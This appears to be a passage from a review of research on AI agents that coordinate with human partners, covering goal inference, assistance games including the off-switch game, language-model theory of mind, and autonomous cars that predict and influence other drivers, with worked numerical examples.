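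*In-context reinforcement learning* is meant to adapt without groups or specialists. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads a record of recent play and chooses the next action, while its weights stay fixed. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions in OvercookedV2. Algorithm Distillation learns from records of other agents' entire training, from their first games to their best ones, so that it might learn how to improve. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict the best action from examples of play. Both trained on about 150 million steps of play with 80 learned partners and were then tested with partners the researchers had programmed by hand.

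| | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

Both methods were hardly better than acting at random in familiar kitchens, and worse in new ones. The method is supposed to raise scores over repeated games with the same partner, but scores did not rise over 100 games. Larger networks, longer records and information about the partner's actions made little difference. In one kitchen the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged −15.9, while random actions averaged 0.

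However, the averages are an imperfect measure of adaptation because they include games that left agents little room to show it. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable partners did nearly all the work, and the team scored between 35 and 40 even when the agent acted at random. With the two least capable kinds of partner, hardly any agent scored above zero. The negative scores in the harder kitchen are stronger evidence than the averages that these agents did not recognise that their usual behaviour was failing.

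So far the partner has had fixed habits and the agent has had to adapt to them. But people adapt too, and two cooks who are both ready to follow can end up waiting for each other. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains agents that can also lead. It starts with partners that each follow a single convention, then trains a second set that can adapt to some conventions but not all. The final agent practises with both kinds, so it has to find out what its partner can do. It learns to try a better convention for a few steps and to give in if its partner does not follow.

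Sriraman and colleagues tested this in three games other than Overcooked. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, their agents scored 10% to 50% more than earlier methods with partners who could adapt, and up to 5% less with partners who could not. In a game of matching actions, their agents refused to match a partner who insisted on the worst convention for three to six rounds, whereas most other agents gave in after one to three. Each refusal lost only that round's points, but in the corridor a mismatch would be a collision, so a robot can use this method only where a failed attempt does little harm.

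### Two people and one machine

A third cook makes adaptation harder, because two people may already be settling into a routine that the machine can disrupt. Sheng and Paleja developed influence-based team steering for such groups. While it builds a collection of practice teams, it pays an agent a bonus when its action makes a teammate more likely to follow up with a useful action soon afterwards. Putting an onion where the next cook can reach it might earn such a bonus, long before there is any soup to score. A separate network then learns to judge how much the current game resembles each practice team. If $p_t(m)$ is the estimated probability of team $m$ and $S(m)$ is that team's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, the current play gets the rating

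$$Q_t = \sum_m p_t(m) \, S(m).$$

During training, the agent earns a further bonus whenever this rating rises. For example, if play looks 70% like a team of quality 0.9 and 30% like one of quality 0.4, the rating is 0.75. If play then comes to look 90% like the better team and 10% like the other, the rating rises by 0.10 to 0.85.

Thirty people took part in the study. Ten played alone with a machine, and the other twenty formed ten pairs, each of which played with a machine as the third cook. Everyone tried three machines in three kitchens. Sheng and Paleja report significant improvements in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size:

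| | Team steering | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, pipeline kitchen | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Two people, forced coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

The two-person result is about 10% better than MEP, but it is based on only ten teams. The game also waited for every player to choose an action before it continued, which removed the time pressure that makes a real kitchen difficult. Most people would start by talking to each other, but the groups were not allowed to.

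GAMMA scored below MEP in both rows. Sheng and Paleja had earlier tested the same methods with a language model, GPT-5-mini, playing partners with three different personalities. In that test, GAMMA averaged 158.6 and MEP 133.7. Those averages cover more kitchens than the two rows do, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a designer who used the simulated people to choose between the two methods would have picked the one that did worse with real people in these two kitchens. In the questionnaires, participants also trusted the machines less than they trusted human teammates.

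## Helping a partner whose goal is hidden

A helper often doesn't know its partner's goal, whereas in Overcooked both cooks know that the aim is to deliver soup. The helper has to work out the goal from what the partner does, such as crossing a kitchen or picking up a key, early enough to help. Researchers often study this in a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, where a player wants one of several coloured gems. The gems often lie behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of its own colour. In the two-player version, a helper can fetch keys and open doors but doesn't know which gem the player wants.

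### From actions to goals

Inverse planning came out of research on how people understand each other. In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people judge each other's goals by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, g).$$

The last factor is the noisily rational formula. One study tested the idea by showing people animations of a figure moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, stopping at various points to ask how likely each goal was. The model's probabilities correlated with the average human ratings at above 0.9 when the model allowed the figure to change its goal on the way, and less closely when it assumed a fixed goal. People revise their opinion quickly when the figure turns round, whereas an observer who assumes a fixed goal needs enough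 new evidence to outweigh everything it saw before. These results show that the model's estimates are similar to people's, but not that either are accurate.

### Partners who plan only part of the way

The noisily rational formula values an action by what the agent could achieve if it acted well afterwards, so it predicts poorly what an agent that hasn't thought ahead will do. Suppose a player who wants the blue gem uses its only key on the nearest door, then finds that it needed the key to reach the gem. An observer who assumes that the player planned the whole route will conclude that it wanted something else. If the mistake lowers the achievable score by 8 points, the formula at $\beta = 1$ makes it about 3,000 times less probable than the best move for a player who wants the blue gem.

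Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, instead model the partner as a planner with limited patience. It searches through possible moves until it has used up a random budget of effort, carries out the partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The search is also slightly erratic. It turns next to state $s$ with probability proportional to

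$$\exp(-f(s, g)/\gamma),$$

where $f(s,g)$ is the cost of reaching $s$ plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Here $\gamma$ sets how erratic the search is and has nothing to do with discounting.

The observer runs copies of this imaginary planner while it watches the real partner. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, works like this:

1. Draw a number of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it.
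2. After each observed move, extend only the plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation.
3. Give more weight to guesses that fit what the partner did, and less to the others.
4. When a few guesses hold nearly all the weight, replace the weak ones with copies of the strong. Then vary some of the copies, either by trying a goal close to where the partner now is or by replanning from the point where the guess and the partner diverged.

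Step 2 saves a lot of computation because the observer doesn't have to solve the whole puzzle for every goal in advance. Step 4 lets the observer reconsider a goal it had discarded.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with a standard method that assumes noisily rational actions. Their algorithm was more accurate in many kinds of puzzle, often with orders of magnitude less computation, and could identify the goal even when the partner backtracked or got irreversibly stuck. But it models mistakes that come from searching too little or too erratically, not those that come from habit, such as always turning left.

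### What the partner says

People also give instructions, usually short ones. "Can you pass me the red key?" is ambiguous if there are three red keys, although it may be obvious which one the person means from where they are walking. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, treat such a request as a fragment of a plan for both parties. Their method, CLIPS, assumes that the person makes a joint plan $\pi$ for goal $g$, picks a few important steps from it, and puts them into words. A language model estimates how probable the words would be, given those steps. The helper then combines words and actions:

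$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi) \prod_{t} P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi) \, P(a_t^h \mid s_t, \pi),$$

where $u_t$ is what the person said at time $t$ and $a_t^h$ is what the person did. If the person's steps make the blue gem seven times as likely as the red, but the request is twice as probable under a plan for the red, the odds come to 3.5 to 1 and the helper's belief in blue is 0.78.

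The formula leaves out the helper's own actions, even though the person's plan covers both parties. If the helper counted its own actions as evidence, and had stood still so far, it would infer that the person wants something that requires no help, and would go on standing still.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS in the gem puzzle and in a simulated household, where the goals included setting a table and preparing ingredients. In one household problem, the person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the helper has to infer how many to bring. CLIPS identified goals more accurately and helped more effectively than the multimodal model GPT-4V, a helper that took instructions literally, and a helper that considered only actions. Its inferences were also close to those of human raters.

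### Whether to help yet

A helper that is fairly sure of the goal may still do better by waiting. Suppose the player is equally likely to want the red gem or the blue gem, and a step towards the gem it wants is worth 2 more than a step away. At $\beta = 1$, the player steps towards that gem with probability $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 0.88$. The helper's belief in red is therefore 0.88 after one step towards the red gem, and $e^4/(e^4 + 1) \approx 0.98$ after two.

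Fetching the right key earns 10 points. Fetching the wrong one costs 20, perhaps because it blocks the player's way. Doing nothing earns 0, and each step spent watching costs 0.5. If the helper acts after one step, it can expect

$$0.88 \times 10 - 0.12 \times 20 \approx 6.4.$$

If it watches one more step, the player either continues towards the red gem or turns back:

| The player's next step | Probability | Belief in red afterwards | Best choice then | Expected points |
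|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards red again | 0.79 | 0.98 | Help with red | 9.46 |
| Back towards blue | 0.21 | 0.50 | Do nothing | 0 |

The value of watching is therefore $0.79 \times 9.46 - 0.5 \approx 7.0$, which is more than 6.4. If the helper can keep watching after the player turns back, this value rises to about 8.7.

Watching helps only if what the helper sees could change its decision. If the penalty for wrong help were 5 points instead of 20, the helper should fetch the red key even at a belief of 0.50. Watching one more step could not make another choice better, so it would only lose the helper half a point.

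The helper could also ask the player what the goal is. If the player always answers truthfully and the interruption deducts 1 point, asking earns 9 points and is better than watching. If the deduction is 2 points, watching is better.

All these figures assume that the helper uses the right value of $\beta$. If the player is more careless, with $\beta = 0.5$, the helper should give the likelier goal a probability of only 0.73 after one step. A helper that assumes $\beta = 1$ and acts immediately after that step will earn 1.9 points on average, instead of the 6.4 it predicts.

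People make a similar trade-off when they watch others for their own benefit. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 people for a treasure hunt in which only one of several wizards of each colour held the amulet that opened a barrier. On each turn, participants could move or watch a player who already knew where the amulets were, and watching cost less than moving. The paper's model watches only when the expected saving from the information is greater than the cost of watching. Across puzzles, the model's watching time correlated with participants' watching time at 0.83, about as closely as two halves of the participants agreed with each other. In one puzzle, people stopped watching after about four steps on average, once it was clear that the other player was heading for a treasure that would give them no useful information. People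 generally watched slightly longer than the model, perhaps because they allowed for a single step being a mistake.

### Assistance games

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the helper's situation into a formal game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Later work calls it an *assistance game*. A person $H$ and a robot $R$ receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; g)$, but only the person knows the goal $g$, and the robot starts with a prior over the possible goals. Both want to maximise

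$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; g)\right].$$

The person in this game has a reason to teach. Someone who only wants to collect reward might go straight to the best spot on a map and stay there. But if a robot is going to take over the task, visiting several good spots may be better, because the robot learns about all of them. Ordinary inverse planning would misinterpret these visits, since it assumes that the person is acting efficiently to collect reward for themselves.

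The robot has a reason to ask, wait or let the person overrule it. A robot with a fixed objective gains nothing from questions about what it should want, but in an assistance game the answers help it earn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this precise for one important case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let $U$ be the value to the person of the robot's intended action, which the robot doesn't know. If the person would stop the action exactly when $U$ is negative, then

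$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

The left side is what the robot expects if it lets the person decide, and the right side is the best it can expect if it decides alone. In the gem example after one step, allowing a veto earns 8.8 and acting alone earns 6.4. The advantage shrinks if the person makes mistakes about when to stop the robot. It disappears if the robot becomes certain, even mistakenly, that its action is good.

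An agent can still help while it waits to learn its partner's goal. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues described a kitchen robot that doesn't know which pie a person wants. It can make the dough, which every pie needs, and find out which filling the person wants before it has to choose one.

Assistance games are very hard to solve exactly. One simplification, used by CLIPS, is to assume a fixed model of how the person behaves and look for the robot's best response to it. CLIPS also chooses the action with the lowest expected cost as if the goal will become known immediately afterwards, which distorts the value of waiting. In the gem example, a helper using this shortcut would value a step of watching at 9.5 points whatever it believed. It would wait for a third step in the same direction, one more than it should, and would never give up a point to ask.

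In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues approximately solved a far larger assistance game with a method called AssistanceZero. A person builds a structure from blocks in the video game Minecraft, and the assistant has to help without seeing the design. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible designs, so it can't keep a separate probability for each. AssistanceZero adapts AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. The assistant can't calculate the reward of a continuation because it doesn't know the design, so it uses a neural network to predict the reward and the person's next actions from what has happened so far.

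The assistant practised with a simulated builder and did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. In a study with real people, it significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish a building. It also learned from corrections, and could treat the builder's removal of a misplaced block as evidence about the rest of the design. But saving actions is only one part of being helpful. The problem is also less open than the huge number of possible designs suggests, because every goal is an arrangement of blocks, and regularities among houses make some arrangements much more likely than others.

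### Wants and mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot reveal what somebody wants. Their argument treats a policy as the product of a reward function $R$, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour, so that $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees only $\pi$. If a player walks to the red gem, at least three explanations fit equally well:

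- It wants the red gem and plans well.
- It wants to stay away from the red gem and always picks the worst action for doing so.
- It wants nothing and is following a habit.

These explanations predict the same actions in every situation, so further observation can't show which is correct. A helper that chose the second would try to keep the player away from the gem.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simpler explanations does not, in general, rule out the strange ones. Given the agent's policy, it takes only a short extra description to say that the agent wants to do exactly what it does, or that it wants the opposite and always fails. Such explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account of a person, with sensible wants and particular human weaknesses, is likely to be more complicated.

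The noisily rational formula rules out the second explanation by requiring $\beta \geq 0$. Observing behaviour cannot confirm this assumption, because reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $Q$ leaves every probability unchanged. The helper also cannot tell strong wishes from careful planning, because behaviour under the formula depends only on the product $\beta Q$. In the gem example, the player would behave identically if a step in the right direction were worth 4 more and $\beta$ were $1/2$. The helper needs to know which is true because it has to weigh the player's wishes against the downsides of helping.

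Armstrong and Mindermann say that goals can still be inferred, but only with *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about how wants relate to behaviour that can't be learned from the behaviour itself. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. In the gem puzzle, it is easy to agree that players want gems. The objection matters more when the range of possible goals is broad and the mistakes are systematic. A helper that sees somebody put off their tax return every evening may conclude that the person values idle evenings, and help to protect that time. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, a 2023 paper on inferring goals from descriptions in words, acknowledges that the noisily rational model can account for unsystematic lapses but not for other forms of imperfect rationality.

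Limited-search models describe one kind of systematic mistake, but someone still has to choose which kind. Asking the person about their goal provides useful evidence, but a spoken answer is also behaviour, so the agent still needs an assumption about how the answer relates to the goal.

Another response is to learn how someone plans from tasks where their goal is known, then use that knowledge when the goal is hidden. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, in small simulated worlds with planners that had built-in biases. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network they used to represent the planner was less accurate than an exact planner, and the lost accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

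In 2025, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues applied a related idea to unfamiliar software teammates in *Learning to Collaborate with Unknown Agents in the Absence of Reward*. The researchers first record play by agents whose rewards they know. When an unknown teammate appears, the method compares its actions with these records and gives more probability to the rewards of agents that acted similarly in similar situations. The method doesn't assume that the teammate plans well, but it does assume that the teammate makes the same sorts of mistakes as the recorded agents. During training, the helpers learn a policy that takes a description of the reward as an input, so they can adapt to a new estimate without further training.

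Zhang and colleagues tested the method in StarCraft II battles, where the unknown teammates gave different weights to keeping their own side alive and damaging the enemy. On one map with eleven kinds of teammate, helpers using the method earned an average reward of 2.31, compared with 2.07 for helpers with a fixed aggressive style and 1.80 for the best helpers trained to handle many possible goals without inferring them. The method scored highest with nine of the eleven kinds. In a simpler pursuit game, it adapted within 5 to 10 rounds of play when teammates' goals changed.

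Zhang and colleagues argue that helpers should average over the possible rewards, because acting on the single most probable one can lead to the wrong policy. In the gem example, a helper that considers only the most probable goal ignores the 20 points lost if it makes a mistake. But an average can also mislead when a teammate is either very cautious or very aggressive, because it describes a moderate teammate who doesn't exist.

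### Language models that propose goals

Most of these methods need somebody to specify the possible goals beforehand, and they can't identify any others. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes an observer that comes up with possible goals as it watches. In one puzzle, somebody stacks lettered blocks to spell a word the observer doesn't know. When the block "i" goes on top of "n", the observer proposes "pink", then uses inverse planning to check that guess against later moves.

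Language models can make such proposals in everyday situations. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) have a language model suggest what a person might want and estimate how likely various actions would be in each case. The method then applies Bayes' rule with ordinary arithmetic. In their main example, somebody walks far enough to see that a Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back to a Chinese one. The sensible conclusion is that the person prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. Out of 20 hypotheses, the method gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%. The same language model, GPT-4o, gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly.

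The arithmetic mattered most for smaller models, which often estimated the separate likelihoods reasonably well but combined them badly. On questions about the goals of people searching for objects in a flat, the method with GPT-4 was correct 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. The method did better than people when the searcher had just updated a belief, but much worse when the searcher held a false belief (46.6% against 76.7%). Gelpí and colleagues also warn that a language model may propose stereotyped goals, which later steps may reinforce.

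Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, improve the likelihoods instead. They train a small language model on simulated household behaviour and use the change in its predictions to correct a much larger model:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(a) \, \frac{\pi_{\text{small, trained}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{small, untrained}}(a)}.$$

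If training doubles the small model's probability for an action, the large model's probability doubles too, before rescaling. On the full set of questions, which includes video and covers beliefs as well as goals, this method scored 81.3% and people scored 93.0%. Without the correction, a model with 405 billion parameters scored only 4.2 points higher than one with 8 billion (69.4% versus 65.2%).

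A language model can also write the whole description of a situation, including its rules, and leave the inference to a planner. LIRAS, the system in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), does this from pictures and written instructions. On a task about students looking for food trucks, its estimates of what the students wanted correlated with human judgements at 0.75, compared with 0.45 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. When LIRAS's own language model did the inference as well as writing the description, the correlation fell to 0.19. In most versions of the gem puzzle, however, o3 did about as well as LIRAS, and it fell clearly behind only when players could reuse a key. LIRAS also needs explicit rules and a picture that divides neatly into squares, and newer language models may need less of this support.

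*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that infers a partner's routine instead of its goal. A language model writes short programs that could have produced the observed actions, and Bayesian updating weights them, favoring shorter ones. If a partner picks up a toy in a bedroom, it may be following a program for tidying the room or one for carrying toys to the chairs in the living room. Once it puts the toy on a chair, the second program gains most of the weight. The method predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than competing methods in two simulated environments, and in a grid world it predicted people's actions about as well as other people did. Such programs can capture habits and conventions, but like any policy they don't explain why the partner acts as it does.

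Most of these experiments test whether a system understands or predicts somebody, but don't require it to help. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) use a language model to control a real robot arm. A person and the robot take turns building one structure from nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and the structure has to match both.

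The robot considers four possible pictures for the person, each with an initial probability of 25%. For each picture, a language model predicts what the person would do and compares this with what the person has done, to update the robot's belief. It also plans the robot's moves and talks to the person, while a conventional program rejects physically impossible moves. Five graduate students worked with this robot, with a version that did not infer the person's picture, and with a robot whose policy came from reinforcement learning with a simulated partner:

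| Robot | Average steps | Average trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Learned policy | 10.2 | 57.1 |

All five participants finished the task with both language-model robots, but only one finished with the learned policy. The other four gave up in frustration, so the learned policy's average number of steps doesn't measure how long the task took to complete. The comparison is also uneven because the learned policy received no information about what the person said. Goal inference saved just over one step on average, which is too small to mean much with five people, but the robot's belief in the correct picture did rise as it watched.

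Simulations without people produced a very different ranking. Two learned policies that had trained together finished all ten games, in an average of five steps. Two language-model planners finished six, and a language-model planner paired with a learned policy finished none within the 15-step limit. Unlike the learned policy, the students could talk to the robot and work around its choices, so they may have done much of the adapting themselves.

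## Merging in traffic: predicting drivers who react to the car

*Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street* (Pritchard, 2016) describes a crash on 14 February 2016 in Mountain View, California, between a city bus and a self-driving Lexus that Google was testing. The Lexus was about to turn right from a lane wide enough for turning cars and through traffic to fit side by side. It detected sandbags around a storm drain and had to move left within the lane to get round them. As it moved over at 2 mph, its left front struck the right side of the bus, which was travelling at 15 mph. Nobody was hurt. This was apparently the first crash that one of Google's cars had caused during testing.

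According to Claims Journal, the car's software had predicted that the bus would yield. The test driver, who saw the bus in the mirror, expected the same. Google supposed that the bus driver had assumed the car would stay put. The two vehicles would have passed safely if everyone had expected the bus to yield, or if everyone had expected the car to wait. With made-up payoffs, the car's first and the bus's second, the situation looks like this:

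| | Bus slows | Bus keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Car pulls out** | 1, 0 | −20, −20 |
| **Car waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

As in the corridor, there are two good ways to coordinate, but here each driver prefers a different one. If the bus slows with probability $p$, pulling out is worth $p - 20(1-p)$ to the car, which is better than waiting only if $p$ is above $20/21$, or about 95%. Chris Urmson, who headed the project, said the car had seen and tracked the bus. Better sensors would not have measured $p$, because whether the bus slowed depended on what its driver expected the car to do, and the car's own movements affected that expectation.

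Google changed its software so that its cars are less likely to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield. In the example, lowering $p$ for buses from 0.97 to 0.80 changes the value of pulling out from 0.37 to −3.2, so the car would wait. The correction is sensible, but it applies to one class of vehicle and, as Google described it, doesn't address how the car's own behaviour affects whether another driver yields.

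### Predicting first and avoiding afterwards

The simplest way to plan is to predict where everyone else will go and then look for a path that avoids them. This can leave a car with no path. Suppose the cars in the next lane drive 10 metres apart and a merging car needs a 12-metre gap. If its planner accurately predicts what those cars will do when nobody merges, it finds only 10-metre gaps, and the car waits indefinitely even though many of the drivers would make room if it started to move over.

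In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*, in which the environment is complicated enough that the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements. Many researchers had blamed uncertainty about how people will move. If the robot's estimate of a pedestrian's speed could be off by 0.5 metres per second, its prediction of the pedestrian's position four seconds later could be off by two metres. The possible positions of a few people can then fill a whole hallway.

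Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that reducing uncertainty about where people are going helps only when the crowd is sparse. A robot that knows exactly where each person is going will still go around a group walking shoulder to shoulder, even if they would let it through. In a crowded cafeteria, one robot ran into a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

His remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. The model starts with a separate probability distribution over the path $f_i$ of each person and of the robot, and combines them:

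$$p(f_R, f_1, \dots, f_n) \propto \prod_i p(f_i) \prod_{i<j} \psi(f_i, f_j).$$

The factor $\psi$ is close to 0 if two paths come too near each other at the same moment, and close to 1 otherwise. If the robot and a person are heading for the same spot, one or both swerve a little in the most probable combinations of paths. The robot then follows its own path from a probable combination and assumes the person will follow theirs.

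Trautman tested this in 488 runs in a university dining hall at peak hours. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, a version that also allowed for several possible destinations did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without the cooperation factor behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Like the Lexus in Mountain View, the robot depended on others to make room, but most people in a cafeteria do step aside for a robot, and one moving at walking pace can usually stop if they don't.

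### Planning through the other driver's response

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, make the response itself part of the plan. Let $x_0$ be the current situation, $u_R$ the car's planned sequence of actions and $u_H$ the human driver's. The car solves one optimisation inside another:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R)\big),$$

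$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H).$$

For each plan it considers, the car works out the reply that would maximise the driver's reward, $R_H$. It then picks the plan that gives the highest value of its own reward, $R_R$, given that reply. Game theorists call this a leader–follower game, with the car as leader. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to other cars and to the edges of the lane. To find the weights, the researchers recorded people in a driving simulator and used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which searches for rewards that make the recorded behaviour likely under the noisily rational model.

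Here is an example with two plans:

| Car's plan | Driver's reward for braking | Driver's reward for keeping speed | Predicted reply | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | −2 | 0 | Keep speed | 0 |
| Merge in front | −2 | −50 | Brake | 5 |

A car can merge in front of another driver if it predicts that the driver will slow down in response. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle would assume that the driver keeps going whether or not the car merges, so it would expect merging in front to cause a crash. In a lane-change scenario from Sadigh and colleagues, the car that treats the human driver as an obstacle merges behind, while the car that predicts the driver's reaction merges ahead.

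Some of the car's behaviour looks like signalling, although nobody programmed signals into it. It backs up slightly at an intersection to get a person to go first, and blocks two lanes to make somebody move into a third. In a user study, Sadigh and colleagues found that the car could change people's driving as planned. This is good evidence that people respond to such moves, but weaker evidence about the rare unresponsive driver, who matters most for safety.

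The method can make a car aggressive because more dangerous plans make the car more confident that the other driver will yield. If the car merges gently, so that a driver who keeps speed gets −3, the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1$ gives only a 0.73 probability that the driver brakes. If the car cuts in so closely that keeping speed gets −50, the probability is almost 1. A car that relies on this model can therefore expect almost anyone to yield if it leaves them no reasonable alternative. The driver's inconvenience also doesn't count against the plan unless the designer includes it in $R_R$.

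The inner optimisation also assumes that the driver reacts to the car's whole plan, including moves it has not made yet, and always reacts in time. Suppose the car loses 100 points in a crash, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of drivers don't react because they are looking at their phones. Merging in front is then worth $5(1-\epsilon) - 100\epsilon$, which is negative if more than one driver in 21 fails to react. The bus driver in Mountain View may have been attentive but expected the car to wait.

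One way to reduce this risk is to find out what kind of driver it is before committing. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car adds a reward for learning about the driver:

$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda \, r_{\text{goal}}.$$

$H(b_t)$ is the entropy of the car's belief at time $t$, which measures how uncertain the car is, and $\lambda$ sets how much making progress matters. Suppose the car thinks a driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, an entropy of 1 bit. It inches forward, the driver slows, and the probability of "attentive" rises to 0.9. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the car gets a reward of 0.53 for what it learned. Sadigh and colleagues found that this kind of probing worked significantly better than only watching. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh,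 2020) includes a related example in which a car decides not to merge when it senses that the driver is distracted.

### Do people keep giving way?

A driver who yields to a pushy car once may not do so every time. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a car that used the nested optimisation to slow people down. Each participant met the car 36 times, with 12 encounters on a highway, 12 at an intersection and 12 at a roundabout. Ten people drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Another 45 watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or try to pass. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions.

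Online, people passed the car significantly more often in their last encounters than in their first. The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection, but at the roundabout they had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. People in the simulator also got significantly further along the road by the end, in all three settings. They had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so they had probably not just become better at driving the simulator.

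Participants in the experiment lost only points in a crash, while real drivers have more to lose. The car's only aims were to slow them down and avoid collisions, and few real cars would drive that way. But a company's fleet would also meet the same commuters far more than 36 times. If enough of them learn from these encounters that an autonomous car backs off when they accelerate, predictions that were accurate when the company collected its data will become wrong.

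Sagheb and colleagues respond with a model in which the driver has a hidden strategy, such as defensive or aggressive, that changes in response to what the car does. The car then plans for later encounters as well as the current one. In a study with 20 drivers, this approach kept people yielding over repeated encounters more effectively than existing methods. However, their definition of influence requires the car's reward to rise but not the person's, so a car that is better at influencing people is not necessarily better for them.

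### Working out where the other driver is going

A car can avoid some of these contests by recognising earlier what the other driver is trying to do. In *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020), the system IGP2 does this by inverse planning, the method that helpers use when their partner's goal is hidden. For each nearby vehicle it does the following:

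1. List the places the vehicle might be heading for, such as the visible ends of the roads it could take. If the vehicle stops in traffic, add "stopping here" to the list.
2. For each goal, find the best route from where the car first saw the vehicle. Let $\hat r$ be the reward of that route, which depends on travel time, smoothness and distance from the vehicle in front.
3. Take the path the vehicle has actually driven so far, and add the best continuation to the same goal. Let $\bar r$ be the reward of this combined route.
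4. Multiply the prior probability of the goal by $\exp(\beta(\bar r - \hat r))$, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
5. Predict up to two routes to each goal, and give the better one a higher probability.

Step 4 calculates how much the driver would have lost by driving this way if they had a given goal. Suppose a vehicle on a roundabout moves to the outer lane and slows down. Compared with the best route, the driver has lost only 0.2 if the goal is the next exit, but 2 if the goal is to continue round. With equal priors and $\beta = 1$, the exit gets a probability of $e^{-0.2}/(e^{-0.2} + e^{-2})$, about 0.86. A waiting car can then enter the roundabout without waiting for the vehicle to leave it.

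IGP2 chooses its actions using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of manoeuvres. Once a second, it runs 30 simulations. At the start of each, it draws a goal and a route for every other vehicle according to their probabilities, so unlikely goals appear in some simulations too. After the 30 simulations, it picks the manoeuvre with the highest estimated value.

Albrecht and colleagues compared IGP2 with simpler planners on 100 variations of each of four traffic situations. The table gives average driving times in seconds:

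| Planner | Changing lanes | Junction | Roundabout | Gap in a queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| IGP2 with only the likeliest goal and route | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Assumes others keep their speed | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Waits for all oncoming priority traffic | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

Goal recognition saved between two and six seconds compared with the most cautious planner, except when changing lanes. In the last situation, a vehicle approaches a queue at a traffic light and stops short, leaving a gap. A driver who only wanted to cross the junction would have no reason to stop there, so IGP2 infers that the driver is letting the car in, and the car merges.

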